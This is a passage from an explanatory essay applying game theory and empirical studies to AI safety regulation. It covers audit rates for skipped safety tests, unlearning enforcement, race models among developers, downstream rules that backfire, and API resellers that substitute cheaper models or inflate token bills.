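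The promise becomes hard to keep once it works, because the regulator is spending $210,000 per developer each year and catching nobody. Given the payoffs in the table, it would do better to stop auditing, and a finance ministry looking for savings could point to an inspection unit with no results. Developers who foresee this will not believe the announcement. A regulator that values compliance for its own sake has more reason to continue, but it still has to persuade whoever pays for the audits.

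A record of no violations is also ambiguous, because it could mean either that developers complied or that the inspector did little checking. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* analyses an authority that delegates monitoring and sees only how many offenders its agent catches. The authority cannot get the agent to monitor as much as it would like. Raising the punishment lowers the maximum amount of monitoring it can obtain, and so can reduce deterrence. One remedy is to count audits instead of offenders caught. A law could require the auditor to carry out a fixed number of audits each year, on developers chosen by public lottery, and to publish a report on each.

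Even a credible promise deters only some developers. The 21% rate works on those that save less than $10.5 million by skipping the test, but a developer that would save $30 million still skips it. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) studies a similar problem, in which a lender or a university checks applicants' claims at a rate it announces beforehand. When applicants differ in what they would lose if caught, the best single audit rate deters only some of them, so some remaining cheating does not prove that the audits have failed. The AI developers that save the most by cutting a corner, and are therefore the hardest to deter, may well be the largest.

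### An application: deleting data from a trained model

Privacy laws in the EU and China let people ask a company to delete their personal data. If the company has already trained a model on the data, erasing the stored copy doesn't remove the data's influence on the model. Training a large model again from scratch is too expensive, so the practical option is machine unlearning, which adjusts the existing model to remove most of that influence. Thorough unlearning makes the model less accurate, so the company is tempted to do less than the law requires, and the person who asked for the deletion cannot see whether it complied.

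Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, turn this into an inspection game. The company chooses a number, ε, for how much influence may remain. Zero means complete removal, and higher values mean less thorough work. The regulator chooses how many tests to run, m, and imposes a fine if the company fails any of them. Each test is statistical and can miss a violation. In the main version of the model, the chance that at least one test catches the company is

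1 − e^(−mε)

Two tests catch a company with ε = 0.5 about 63% of the time. They catch one with ε = 0.1 only 18% of the time, and the regulator would need ten tests to reach 63%. The probability of detection therefore depends on how much the company cuts corners as well as on the regulator's effort. Real tests would probably do worse, since the formula assumes that the regulator has the best possible test and that repeated tests of the same model make independent mistakes.

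Fines improve compliance in this model, even though both sides choose at the same time. The company picks from a continuous range instead of choosing between complying and cheating, which is one of the conditions under which Hirshleifer and Rasmusen expect the paradox to fail. But each increase in the fine has less effect than the last. In simulations, ε dropped sharply while fines were small and began to level off once fines passed about twice the cost of one test.

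When fines are high and there are many deletion requests, the regulator can run fewer tests and still catch more violations. Removing more data damages the AI model more, so the company unlearns the data less thoroughly, which makes its shortfall easier to detect. Lin and colleagues see a parallel in China, where rules introduced in 2025 call for less frequent privacy audits. This is weak support for their theoretical model, because governments reduce audits for many reasons.

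Committing to a number of tests in advance strengthens deterrence only if the regulator wants to deter. In the analysis of disclosure, a regulator always meets its own goals better by announcing the number than by keeping it secret. But those goals include its budget as well as privacy, and it counts fines as income. If it gives the budget enough weight, it uses the announcement to promise fewer tests, so companies unlearn less thoroughly and it collects more in fines.

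In the simulations, disclosure raised the regulator's payoff by up to 563% compared with secrecy, and the company's by up to 41%. These figures mean little outside the model, because Lin and colleagues calibrated it on a program with 7,850 parameters that recognises handwritten digits, and chose the fines and costs themselves.

### Past violations and future profits

The games so far treat each decision as a one-off, but regulators and companies deal with each other repeatedly. According to *Regulatory Dealing*, the US Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursues the violations it observes, and the expected penalty for a company it does pursue is small compared with the cost of complying, yet companies often comply. Winston Harrington proposed an explanation in 1988. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) describes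 a model of this kind, in which the regulator keeps two groups of companies, with different inspection rates and fines, and moves companies between them according to their record.

The earlier example of the $10 million safety test shows how this can help, now with the fine capped at $30 million. The regulator audits trusted developers 10% of the time and watched ones 50% of the time, and an audit still finds a skipped test half the time. A developer caught skipping the test joins the watched group or stays in it, and a watched developer returns to the trusted group after a clean audit.

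A watched developer that thinks only about this year skips the test, because skipping saves $10 million and the expected fine is only $7.5 million. But running the test raises its chance of a clean audit from 25% to 50%, and so its chance of returning to the trusted group, where skipping the test is worth $8.5 million a year after fines. If the developer values next year's money at 90% of this year's, that higher chance of returning is worth about $3.2 million. This is more than the $2.5 million it gives up by running the test, so it complies for as long as the regulator watches it.

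The developer goes back to skipping the test once the regulator trusts it again. With these figures, it spends about one year in eleven under watch and complies only in that year. This is still better than auditing every developer at the same average rate of about 14%, which would achieve no compliance at all. But the scheme gets companies to comply by letting them skip the test later, which is a poor basis for rules against rare disasters.

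The model also requires information that an AI regulator may not have. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, shows that Harrington's result can fail when companies differ and the regulator does not know what compliance costs them. AI developers differ greatly in size, and usually only the company running a safeguard knows what it costs. In Cason and Gangadharan's laboratory version of the model, people changed their behaviour less sharply than the model predicts. *Regulatory Dealing* offers another explanation for decent compliance despite low fines, in which an agency overlooks some violations in exchange for better compliance elsewhere. This pattern therefore does not show that a regulator is using Harrington's scheme.

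Repeated dealings also enlarge L, because exposure can end a profitable relationship. The API provider in the earlier example earns $3 on a million tokens served honestly and $4 more if it substitutes a cheaper model. Suppose the customer buys a million tokens a month, would stay indefinitely, and would leave for good on discovering a swap. If the provider discounts future profit by 1% a month, the customer's future business is worth $297. Substituting for one month is then unprofitable, even without a fine, if the customer has more than about a 1.3% chance of noticing.

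The chance of detection must be much higher when the relationship will end soon. If only eleven months remain after the current one, the provider has about $33 to lose, and the chance of detection must be about 12%. In the final month, it has no future profits to lose. Future profits also do not protect people who were never customers, since they cannot punish a developer by leaving.

### Caps, false accusations and wrong guesses

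If fines are capped, detection cannot be rare if it is to deter developers. If the law limited the fine for dropping the $50 million filter to $100 million, and lost business still came to $200 million, the detection probability would have to be at least 50/300, or about 17%. In the inspection game, a cap below $20 million would make deterrence impossible even if the regulator audited every developer every time.

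Auditors can also make mistakes about developers that complied. Suppose they wrongly conclude in 5% of audits of such developers that a test was skipped. Skipping the test then raises the chance of a fine per audit from 5% to 50%, rather than from zero to 50%, so developers have less to gain by complying. The audit rate needed for deterrence rises from 20% to 22.2%, and each honest developer pays an average of $1.1 million a year in undeserved fines.

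The risk of making a false accusation can also weaken an auditor's incentive to challenge. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) use an inspection game to train two AI models, one that answers programming questions and one that can challenge the answers. In their equilibrium formula, a larger penalty for unfounded challenges leads to more bad answers, because challenging is worthwhile for the auditing model only when bad answers are common enough to make up for its mistakes. A regulator that fears a lawsuit or public embarrassment after every mistake is in a similar position.

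Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that more auditing raises total welfare until there is just enough to deter cheating. Beyond that point welfare falls, because further audits only add false accusations. They also find that an institution that does not bear the harm of false accusations prefers rare checks with severe penalties, while a planner who counts that harm prefers frequent checks with mild penalties. False accusations are therefore a reason to distrust Becker's cheapest policy, under which a wrongly accused developer would face a ruinous fine.

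Finally, developers act on their own estimate of the detection probability, which may be far off. A 10% chance of losing $500 million is an expected penalty of $50 million, but managers who think the chance is 2% will put it at $10 million, and may drop a filter they would otherwise have kept. They have to estimate both whether an authority will find a violation and whether it will act on it. Lin and colleagues cite a finding that only 1.3% of investigations by EU data protection authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. Some of the companies investigated had presumably done nothing wrong, but a manager who knew the figure might reasonably expect leniency.

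### Evidence from Danish taxpayers

The best test of these ideas outside the laboratory comes from tax enforcement. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment on a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers in Denmark. Tax officials thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of them and did not audit the other half. The following year, the researchers randomly selected people in both groups to receive letters threatening an audit.

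In the audits, taxpayers evaded far less on income that employers, banks and similar bodies report directly to the tax authority than on income known only from their own declarations. When a third party has reported the income, a false return contradicts a record the authority already holds. The working-paper version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* puts the evasion rate at 0.3% for third-party-reported income and 37% for self-reported income. Third parties report 95% of all income in Denmark, which keeps total evasion low. According to NBER's summary, *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, the researchers attribute this low evasion more to the difficulty of cheating than to moral reluctance.

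The comparison fits Becker's condition well, since third-party reports push p close to 1. But people were not randomly assigned to one kind of income or the other, and those who declare their own earnings may differ from employees in other ways, including their willingness to take risks. The letters are stronger evidence because they were sent to people at random. Kleven and colleagues found that the letters changed how much income people declared themselves, and the effect was larger when the letter stated a higher probability of an audit. People therefore responded to the announced p even though the penalties stayed the same.

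Two of these points should also apply to AI developers. Announcing an audit rate can change behaviour before any audit takes place, as the argument for commitment requires. Independent records that would contradict a false statement probably deter it more than an appeal to honesty does, even in a country where most people pay their taxes.

The Danish percentages do not carry over to AI developers. An employer and an employee both know what a salary was, and each can record it. A decision to stop a safety test after two days instead of two weeks may leave no record outside the company, and even a complete record would not show whether two days were enough. Denmark's tax authority also backed its letters with an established audit system. A new AI regulator that has never audited anyone could send the same letter, but developers would have much less reason to believe it.

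## How do rivals, business partners and customers change what pays?

In practice, the amount a developer saves by skipping a test depends on other companies, since a week of testing costs more when a rival could use that week to sign up customers. The inspection game treats this amount as fixed.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an extreme case, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI and only one can win. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. A disaster is worth 0 to every team, and winning safely is worth 1. A team that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − e, where e is the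 enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster.

A team that reduces its safety slightly is more likely to win, but more likely to cause a disaster if it does. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, these effects balance at a safety level of μ/(en), where n is the number of teams. If that fraction is above 1, teams choose full safety. More teams or more enmity make the winner less safe. A higher μ makes the winner safer, because skill then matters more to the result and a team gains less by taking risks. The table shows the probability of disaster when μ = 1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

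| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every row, disaster is least likely when teams do not know how close the race is. When capabilities are public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e. With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 80%. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety to overtake. Teams without this information cannot respond to a narrow lead in this way.

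This result weakens the case for developers publishing more about their progress, but it does not always hold. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites a later model in which publishing capabilities reduces risk, except when the race is highly rivalrous and cutting corners almost guarantees victory. The teams in the original model also choose their level of safety only once, so they cannot respond if they learn that a rival is cutting corners.

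### The dilemma zone

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, ask when a race makes firms less careful than they would like to be. In their model, two firms compete for a prize. A firm that skips safety develops s times as fast, but has only a probability p of avoiding a disaster that destroys everything it has earned. Firms of equal speed share the prize, and a faster firm takes all of it. Han and colleagues average winnings over the length of the race, so a prize won s times as fast is worth s times as much.

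Suppose the prize is worth 100 to a firm that wins it at normal speed, and is so large that earnings along the way hardly matter. The table shows what a firm gets on average. The figures in brackets are for s = 1.5 and p = 0.4 (a 60% risk of disaster).

| | Rival is safe | Rival skips safety |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is safe | 50 | 0 |
| Firm skips safety | 100ps (60) | 50ps (30) |

Two safe firms do better than two unsafe ones when 50 > 50ps, which means p < 1/s. To predict which choice will spread as firms copy their more successful rivals, Han and colleagues compare what each earns against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Safety earns 25 on average and skipping it earns 75ps, so firms settle on safety only when p < 1/(3s). *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023), which later added private regulators to the game, prints both inequalities the other way round, but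 that would make firms more careful when disaster was less likely.

At s = 1.5, once the risk of disaster exceeds 33%, the firms are better off if both are safe, but they settle on safety only once the risk exceeds 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between these figures the dilemma zone. For risks up to about 67%, a firm earns more by skipping safety whatever its rival does. Between 67% and 78%, it earns more by skipping safety only if its rival does too, so two firms that trusted each other could both stay safe. With five teams, the upper edge of the zone rises to about 94%, because a single unsafe team can beat all the others.

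When the prize is far off and everyday income matters more, firms can instead be safer than is best for them as a group. With the paper's example figures and no monitoring, firms that start safe and then copy each other's last move tend to stay safe once the risk exceeds 25%. Yet they would earn more together by skipping safety whenever the risk is below 50%. Han and colleagues conclude that a government should find out which kind of race it faces before it regulates.

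But they measure social welfare by the firms' own average payoff. They classify skipping safety as better for society when the risk is below 33%, but the calculation shows only that it is better for the two firms. Counting harm to anyone else would lower that threshold and widen the zone. They also assume that a safe firm gets nothing even if its unsafe rival has a disaster, which makes the zone look too wide. If the safe firm received the prize instead, the upper edge would fall from 78% to about 54%.

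### Does safety slow a firm down?

Both models assume that being careful slows a firm down, which isn't always true. Jensen and colleagues point out that few people would buy a self-driving car that performed well but was unsafe, so safety work can help make a product competitive. Anthropic's newer filters add only about 1% to its compute, which is very unlikely to decide a race.

In Han and colleagues' model, however, the dilemma zone runs from 1% to 67% at s = 1.01, wider than at s = 1.5, because even a slightly faster firm takes the whole prize. This is a reason to distrust the model when safety takes little time. It also suggests that the winner's share of the prize matters as much as the time safety takes. Askell and colleagues note that being first is not always an advantage, since a company that enters a market later can learn from the leader's research and has a clearer view of customers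 and regulation. AI development may also have no finish line, in which case a developer can make up a lost week.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that haste reduces safety but disputes that racing is in a competitor's interest. It rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. Racing makes opponents more likely to race too, so a competitor deciding whether to speed up should not treat its opponents' pace as fixed.

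These disagreements are hard to settle with evidence. Han and colleagues say they built a theoretical model because data on the AI race are hard to obtain, and neither they nor Armstrong and colleagues estimate the values in their models from real companies. The 33% and 78% boundaries show how the result depends on speed and risk, but not which side of either boundary any real developer is on.

### Helping one competitor

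A government that cannot stop a race might try to influence who wins it, for example by giving a careful developer cheap compute. Whether this helps depends on how the developer uses the compute. In Jensen and colleagues' model, each firm divides its compute between performance, which raises its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the risk of a disaster that would hurt every firm.

Suppose that quadrupling the compute used for performance doubles performance, and quadrupling the compute used for safety doubles the odds of avoiding disaster at any given level of performance. If doubling performance also makes the system harder to secure and halves those odds, a firm that quadruples both uses of compute ends up exactly as safe as before. If doubling performance cuts the odds to a quarter, the firm ends up with half its original odds. In this second case, cheaper compute for every firm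 makes a disaster more likely, and more expensive compute makes it less likely.

Subsidising only one firm can raise or lower the risk of disaster. A large enough subsidy makes disaster very unlikely, because the favoured firm gets so far ahead that it can win and still spend heavily on safety. A small subsidy can increase the risk by bringing a firm level with its rival, which gives both a reason to cut safety. If safety and performance conflict strongly, subsidising the more productive firm is therefore better than subsidising the weaker one.

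Supporting the more careful competitor also does not always improve safety. Jensen and colleagues describe a firm as safety-conscious if it believes that safety is hard to achieve. Subsidising such a firm usually helps when its beliefs differ greatly from its rivals', but often reduces safety when it is only somewhat more cautious. A government would have to judge which firm is more cautious and by how much. The benefit of a large subsidy also depends on the prize being fixed. A leader that could earn more by advancing further might spend its subsidised compute on advancing instead of on safety.

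### A weak rule on the downstream firm

Many AI products pass through two companies. An upstream developer trains a general-purpose model, and a downstream firm adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak safety rule for the downstream firm alone can make the final product less safe than no rule at all. A government might reasonably choose to regulate only that firm, since the risks depend on the use.

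The order of moves explains why. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety, and the two firms agree on how to share their revenue. The upstream developer then decides how much to invest in safety, and the downstream firm decides how much to add. In the simplest version of the model, customers pay more for a safer product and each firm's costs rise with the square of the safety it contributes.

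In an example with invented figures, each unit of final safety brings in $4 million, which the firms share equally. Contributing one unit of safety costs a firm $1 million, and contributing two units costs it $4 million.

| Minimum safety required | Upstream contributes | Downstream adds | Final safety | Upstream profit | Downstream profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | $3m | $3m |
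| 1.6 from downstream only | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | $3.2m | $0.64m |
| 1 from upstream, 1.6 from downstream | 1 | 1 | 2 | $3m | $3m |
| 2 from upstream, 4 from downstream | 2 | 2 | 4 | $4m | $4m |

Without a rule, the product reaches a safety level of 2. A rule requiring the downstream firm to reach 1.6 lowers safety to that minimum. The upstream developer knows that the downstream firm must meet the rule even if it receives a model with no safety work. By contributing nothing, the developer gives up some revenue but saves $1 million, leaving it $200,000 better off. The downstream firm then does all the safety work and has no reason to exceed the minimum. In this example, a downstream rule above 2 would raise final safety, but the upstream developer would still contribute only enough to keep the downstream firm from quitting.

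A minimum for the upstream developer prevents this, and suitable minimums for both firms can leave both better off. Without rules, each firm pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half the revenue it brings in, so both invest too little. Each would gain if both invested more, and the rules let each firm count on the other to do so.

The example fixes the revenue split, whereas in the paper the firms bargain over it after they learn the rules. Laufer and colleagues find that weak downstream rules backfire in a wide range of settings, as long as the upstream developer would otherwise invest something in safety and the downstream firm would make a profit. They also assume penalties are strict enough for firms to obey the rules. If the regulator caught only some violations, a downstream firm left with little profit would have a strong reason to violate even the weak standard.

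### Restraint without a regulator

Rivals may also be able to restrain each other. Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make this easier: developers trust each other, they gain a lot if all cooperate, a developer loses little if it cooperates alone, it gains little by exploiting a cautious rival, and all lose a lot if nobody cooperates. In the dilemma-zone example, a firm gains only 10 by cutting corners when its rival stays safe (60 instead of 50), but loses 30 by staying safe when its rival cuts corners (0 instead of 30). Fear of being exploited is therefore a bigger obstacle to cooperation there than the temptation to exploit.

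A conditional commitment reduces that fear, because the company promises to hold back only while its rivals do. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed that this would be better but doubted that anyone could enforce such an agreement.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out when two firms that care only about profit would restrain themselves without enforcement. Each firm chooses how fast to develop its technology, while safety research advances at a slower, fixed speed. If the more advanced firm's technology gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible.

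Suppose that a firm's own development at full speed adds 20% a year to its profit, its rival's subtracts 10%, and safety research moves at half of full speed. Profits then grow by 10% a year if both firms race and by 5% if both slow to the pace of safety research. Joint restraint gives up 5% a year, so it is worthwhile only if racing carries a risk of disaster of at least 5% a year. If its rival always races, a firm that holds back gives up 10% a year, half of what its own development would add, so it races too unless the risk exceeds 10%.

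When the annual danger is between 5% and 10%, both racing and restraint are equilibria. Firms can sustain restraint through a conditional threat, in which each keeps pace with safety research as long as the other does and races forever if the other breaks away. Below 5%, this threat fails. The thresholds rise with the profits at stake. If developing at full speed added 40% to a firm's profits and a rival doing so subtracted 20%, the thresholds would be 10% and 20% a year, so firms in a fast-growing industry would accept more danger. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' own lost profits, and note that restraint would be easier if firms also cared about the harm to society.

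The threat depends on each firm noticing in time that the other has sped up. A developer can work on a model internally for months before rivals see it, and by then they cannot undo its lead. With the original figures and future profits discounted at 15% a year, firms can sustain restraint despite a delay of up to about two years if the risk of disaster is 6% a year, but only one year if the risk is 5.5%. Outside evaluators working inside each company could shorten the delay. Publishing progress makes restraint easier in this model because firms can respond to what they see, whereas it has the opposite effect in Armstrong and colleagues' race.

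Firms still need to trust each other even when they can see what their rivals do. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can stop permanently but suspect that their rival never will. If trust is low enough, both continue until disaster strikes. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can do harm at first, because it reduces the downside of waiting for the rival to stop, so each firm would rather stop second. Stopping first becomes worthwhile again only when detection is faster still.

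*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In its model, competitors race to deploy however large the shared catastrophe would be, because they lose so much by coming second. A firm that expects its rival to deploy anyway faces the catastrophe whatever it does, so the threat gives it no reason to hold back alone. A larger catastrophe would give it more reason to hold back only if its own caution made the catastrophe less likely, for example because the rival would respond to that caution.

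Companies could also agree to compete for a smaller prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends Armstrong and colleagues' race model with a promise to donate part of any extremely large profits to good causes. The promise takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no company risks being bound alone. In the race between two teams with e = 1 and public capabilities, suppose both pledge half the prize and value each donated dollar at 80% of a dollar kept. The formulas then give a 45% chance of disaster instead of 67%, and each team's expected payoff rises from 0.17 to 0.36.

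The result depends on the 80%. For a company that places no value on the donations, the clause halves what it can win and offers it nothing if it loses, so its choice of safety stays the same. Even companies that care about the causes funded would need to trust the winner to pay, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with such enormous profits might have the power to obstruct the courts.

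### What customers can enforce

Like the API provider in the earlier example, a developer has a financial reason to keep its customers' trust only if their future business is worth more than it could gain by cheating. The economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler argued in 1981 that an honest seller must therefore earn a premium, meaning a price above its costs. Suppose a developer earns a premium of $20 million a year because customers trust it, which is worth $200 million today at a discount rate of 10%. Skipping a $10 million test is then unprofitable if there is more than a 5% chance that customers will find out and leave. If a price war cut the premium to $2 million a year, skipping the test would be unprofitable only if that chance were above 50%.

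Price competition can therefore weaken the incentive to keep promises even as it benefits customers. A premium also attracts new competitors, who could undercut the price until the premium disappears. In Klein and Leffler's account, sellers prevent this by spending the premium on assets, such as a brand name, that would lose their value if customers stopped trusting the seller.

Customers must also keep checking. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models trust as checking less often, which saves the user time or money. Suppose a user can adopt a developer's product in each of ten rounds. Each time the user does, the developer earns 10, minus either 3 for making the product safe or an expected penalty of 1 if it is unsafe. If the user checks every time and leaves after one bad experience, a safe developer averages 7 a round and an unsafe one 0.9. If the user never checks,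 the unsafe developer averages 9 and the safe one still averages 7.

Checking therefore deters cheating even when penalties are weak. But like the regulator's audits in the inspection game, checking stops being worthwhile once most developers are safe, and developers then gain from cheating again. A penalty above the cost of safety, which is 3 in this example, prevents this. Penalties alone are not enough, though. If users avoid AI altogether, a developer that invests in safety gains nothing from it, so developers have no reason to start. Bashir and colleagues find that safe and widely used AI requires both penalties above the cost of safety and a cost of checking low enough that users keep doing it at least occasionally.

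Journalists could do some of the checking for users. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes et al., 2025) compares users who pay for a careful news outlet with users who follow a free one that recommends products at random. With the same revenue of 10 and safety cost of 3, and every user following the careful outlet, developers earn more by being safe only if the outlet is right more than 65% of the time. In the paper's simulations, cooperation collapses if reports are too unreliable or too expensive, or if safety is too expensive. Careful outlets also lose paying readers once almost every product is safe.

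Correia da Fonseca and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which Google's AI search feature suggested adding glue to pizza sauce. The answer spread on social media and in the press, and Google improved the feature. Anyone could see that mistake in the product, but the press would need a source inside the company or access to its records to expose a skipped safety test.

Customers and the press cannot make buyers punish a company for harm that falls only on other people. Askell and colleagues give the example of facial recognition software, which can violate the privacy of people who never agreed to its use. Microsoft, which sold this technology, asked for regulation that would require companies to reduce these risks. Such a rule would also bind its competitors, so Microsoft could add safeguards without losing customers to a company that did not.

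## Do providers serve cheaper models than they sell, and can customers prevent it?

API providers usually charge a fixed price per token, regardless of what the token costs to produce, so they profit from any change that lowers their costs or raises the token count without customers noticing.

The provider can lower its costs by substituting a cheaper model, as described earlier, or by quantizing the model, which means storing it less precisely. A trained model consists of billions of numbers called weights, and developers often store each of them in 16 bits. A quantized copy uses 8 or 4 bits, so it needs half or a quarter of the memory and usually runs faster. The loss of quality can be very small. In tests by Cai and colleagues, a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion weights answered 78.2% of questions correctly on a general-knowledge test, and its 8-bit copy answered 77.8%. Quantizing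 a model is cutting a corner only if the provider sells the copy as the original.

A provider can overstate the token count without changing the answer. Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, point out that the same text can be divided into tokens in several ways. "Morocco" might be one token or three ("Mor", "oc" and "co"), and only the provider sees which the model used. Customers also pay for the long hidden text that reasoning models write before they answer. According to Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, overstating the token count of this text leaves no trace in the answer.

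A provider can also make the model write more, for example by adding an instruction the customer never sees. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, tried five methods on four models. Each made the average answer more than ten times as long, while accuracy fell by an average of only 1.9 percentage points.

The table extends the earlier example, in which a million tokens sell for $9 and cost $6 to produce with the large model or $2 with the small one. The added assumptions are that quantizing the large model cuts its cost to $4 and that a provider that inflates its bills does so by 20%.

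| What the provider does | Customer pays | Provider spends | Provider's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serves the large model honestly | $9.00 | $6.00 | $3.00 |
| Serves the small model | $9.00 | $2.00 | $7.00 |
| Serves a quantized copy of the large model | $9.00 | $4.00 | $5.00 |
| Bills 20% more tokens for the same text | $10.80 | $6.00 | $4.80 |
| Makes the large model write 20% more | $10.80 | $7.20 | $3.60 |

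Making the model write more earns the provider the least here, because the provider has to generate the extra tokens. But customers would find the charge hard to dispute, since the model did produce every token billed.

### What tests of real services have found

Models with published weights are the easiest to check, because anyone with enough chips can run a genuine copy and compare. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) did this in summer 2024 for four Llama models hosted by nine companies. They tested 31 endpoints, each of which is one model as offered by one company. Their test collects about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts and counts how often two answers have the same token in the same position. If answers from one source, either the endpoint or the genuine copy, match each other more often than they match answers from the other, the two models probably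 differ.

Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed the test. At the 5% error rate Gao and colleagues used in their simulations, chance would explain only one or two failures. Some endpoints differed more from Meta's weights than an entirely different model would have. In the simulations, the test typically detected an alteration 77% of the time, so some of the 20 endpoints that passed may also have differed from the original. Each audit cost less than $1.

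These results describe services as they were two years ago, and a failed test does not prove that anyone was saving money. The host may have set up its software badly or added a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-written. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, found a harmless cause when they applied Gao and colleagues' method to a Mistral model on Hugging Face's service. The model failed every time because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. After they put the space back, it failed only 21% of the time.

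The evidence against resellers is more worrying. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", which resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often at a discount and in countries where the developers do not sell. They found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 research papers. Individuals who gave no verifiable identity ran 15 of them, and four had closed by the time of writing. Such sellers have little reputation or future business to lose.

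Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on each of three popular services, for a total of 24 endpoints. They used a fingerprinting method, which compares an endpoint's answers to a set of chosen questions with those of known models and picks the closest match. Eleven endpoints (46%) appeared to serve a different model from the one advertised. On two services, the answers sold as GPT-5 resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small model that anyone can download. To measure the method's error rates, the researchers set up six endpoints of their own, three serving the advertised model and three serving a substitute. The method wrongly flagged endpoints serving the advertised model 3% of the time and missed substitutions 5% of the time. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about one of the 24 endpoints if all of them served the advertised model.

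Five of the 11 mismatches, however, do not look like cost-cutting, because the apparent substitute was a larger model or another version of the one ordered. One service's GPT-4o mini, for example, looked like the more expensive GPT-4o. A seller has no obvious reason to make such swaps on purpose, so careless routing or errors in the fingerprinting may explain some of the mismatches. Zhang and colleagues stress that a fingerprint match does not prove which model was running or what the seller intended, and that their results do not extend to the other 14 services.

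The largest loss of quality is also hard to explain. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of questions correctly on a medical exam when the researchers bought it from Google, but only about 37% through each of the three resellers. Yet the fingerprint matched Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three, so a swapped model is not the obvious cause.

Substitution can also be hard to notice. The model one reseller sold as GPT-4o mini resembled Qwen2.5-7B, another small downloadable model. When Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B directly, it scored 43% on a set of advanced science questions, against 45% for the real GPT-4o mini, so a customer who spot-checked the service with those questions would probably have been satisfied. The gap was larger on competition mathematics, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 3% and GPT-4o mini scored 14%.

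Shadow APIs can also mislead researchers who use them to study how easily models produce dangerous answers, by making a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. Against one jailbreak, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a harmfulness score of 0.90 when bought from Google and about 0.67 through the resellers, so a researcher who used a reseller would have underestimated the danger of the real model.

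There is less evidence on overbilling. Chen and colleagues looked for signs that services were making models write too much. They asked each question twice, the second time adding a request that encourages a longer answer. This makes an honest service's answers much longer, but has little effect if the service has already stretched them. Seven of 15 real services showed signs of stretching. On models where the researchers knew whether answers had been stretched, the method raised a false alarm less than 2% of the time. But Chen and colleagues count any undisclosed change that lengthens answers, even one the provider made to improve them, so the seven services may not all have been trying to raise their bills. They also cite audits that found bills wrong by up to 62.8% at commercial gateways, which pass requests on to other companies' models.

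None of this is strong evidence that frontier developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic serve cheaper models than they advertise when they sell directly to customers. Guo and colleagues mention complaints on OpenAI's user forum in 2024 that its models had become lazier or more stupid, but these are anecdotes. Frontier developers also have much more future business to lose than an anonymous reseller.

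But the lack of a documented case is not very reassuring, because outsiders would struggle to document one. Zhang and colleagues treated the developers' own services as genuine, so their study could not have shown a developer substituting a model. Nobody outside the company has a copy of a closed model (one whose weights are secret) to compare with the service. Customers can compare the model's answers today with its answers last month, but a difference doesn't show that the developer broke a promise.

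### What each check costs and misses

Customers who see only a model's text have the weakest tools for detecting a substitution. Asking the model what it is reveals at most its family, and when Cai and colleagues asked about size or precision, fewer than 5% of the answers were right. Programs trained to recognise a model's style can tell unrelated models apart about 98% of the time, but do no better than chance at telling a model from its quantized copy. Gao and colleagues' test is almost useless if only a fifth of the answers come from the quantized copy.

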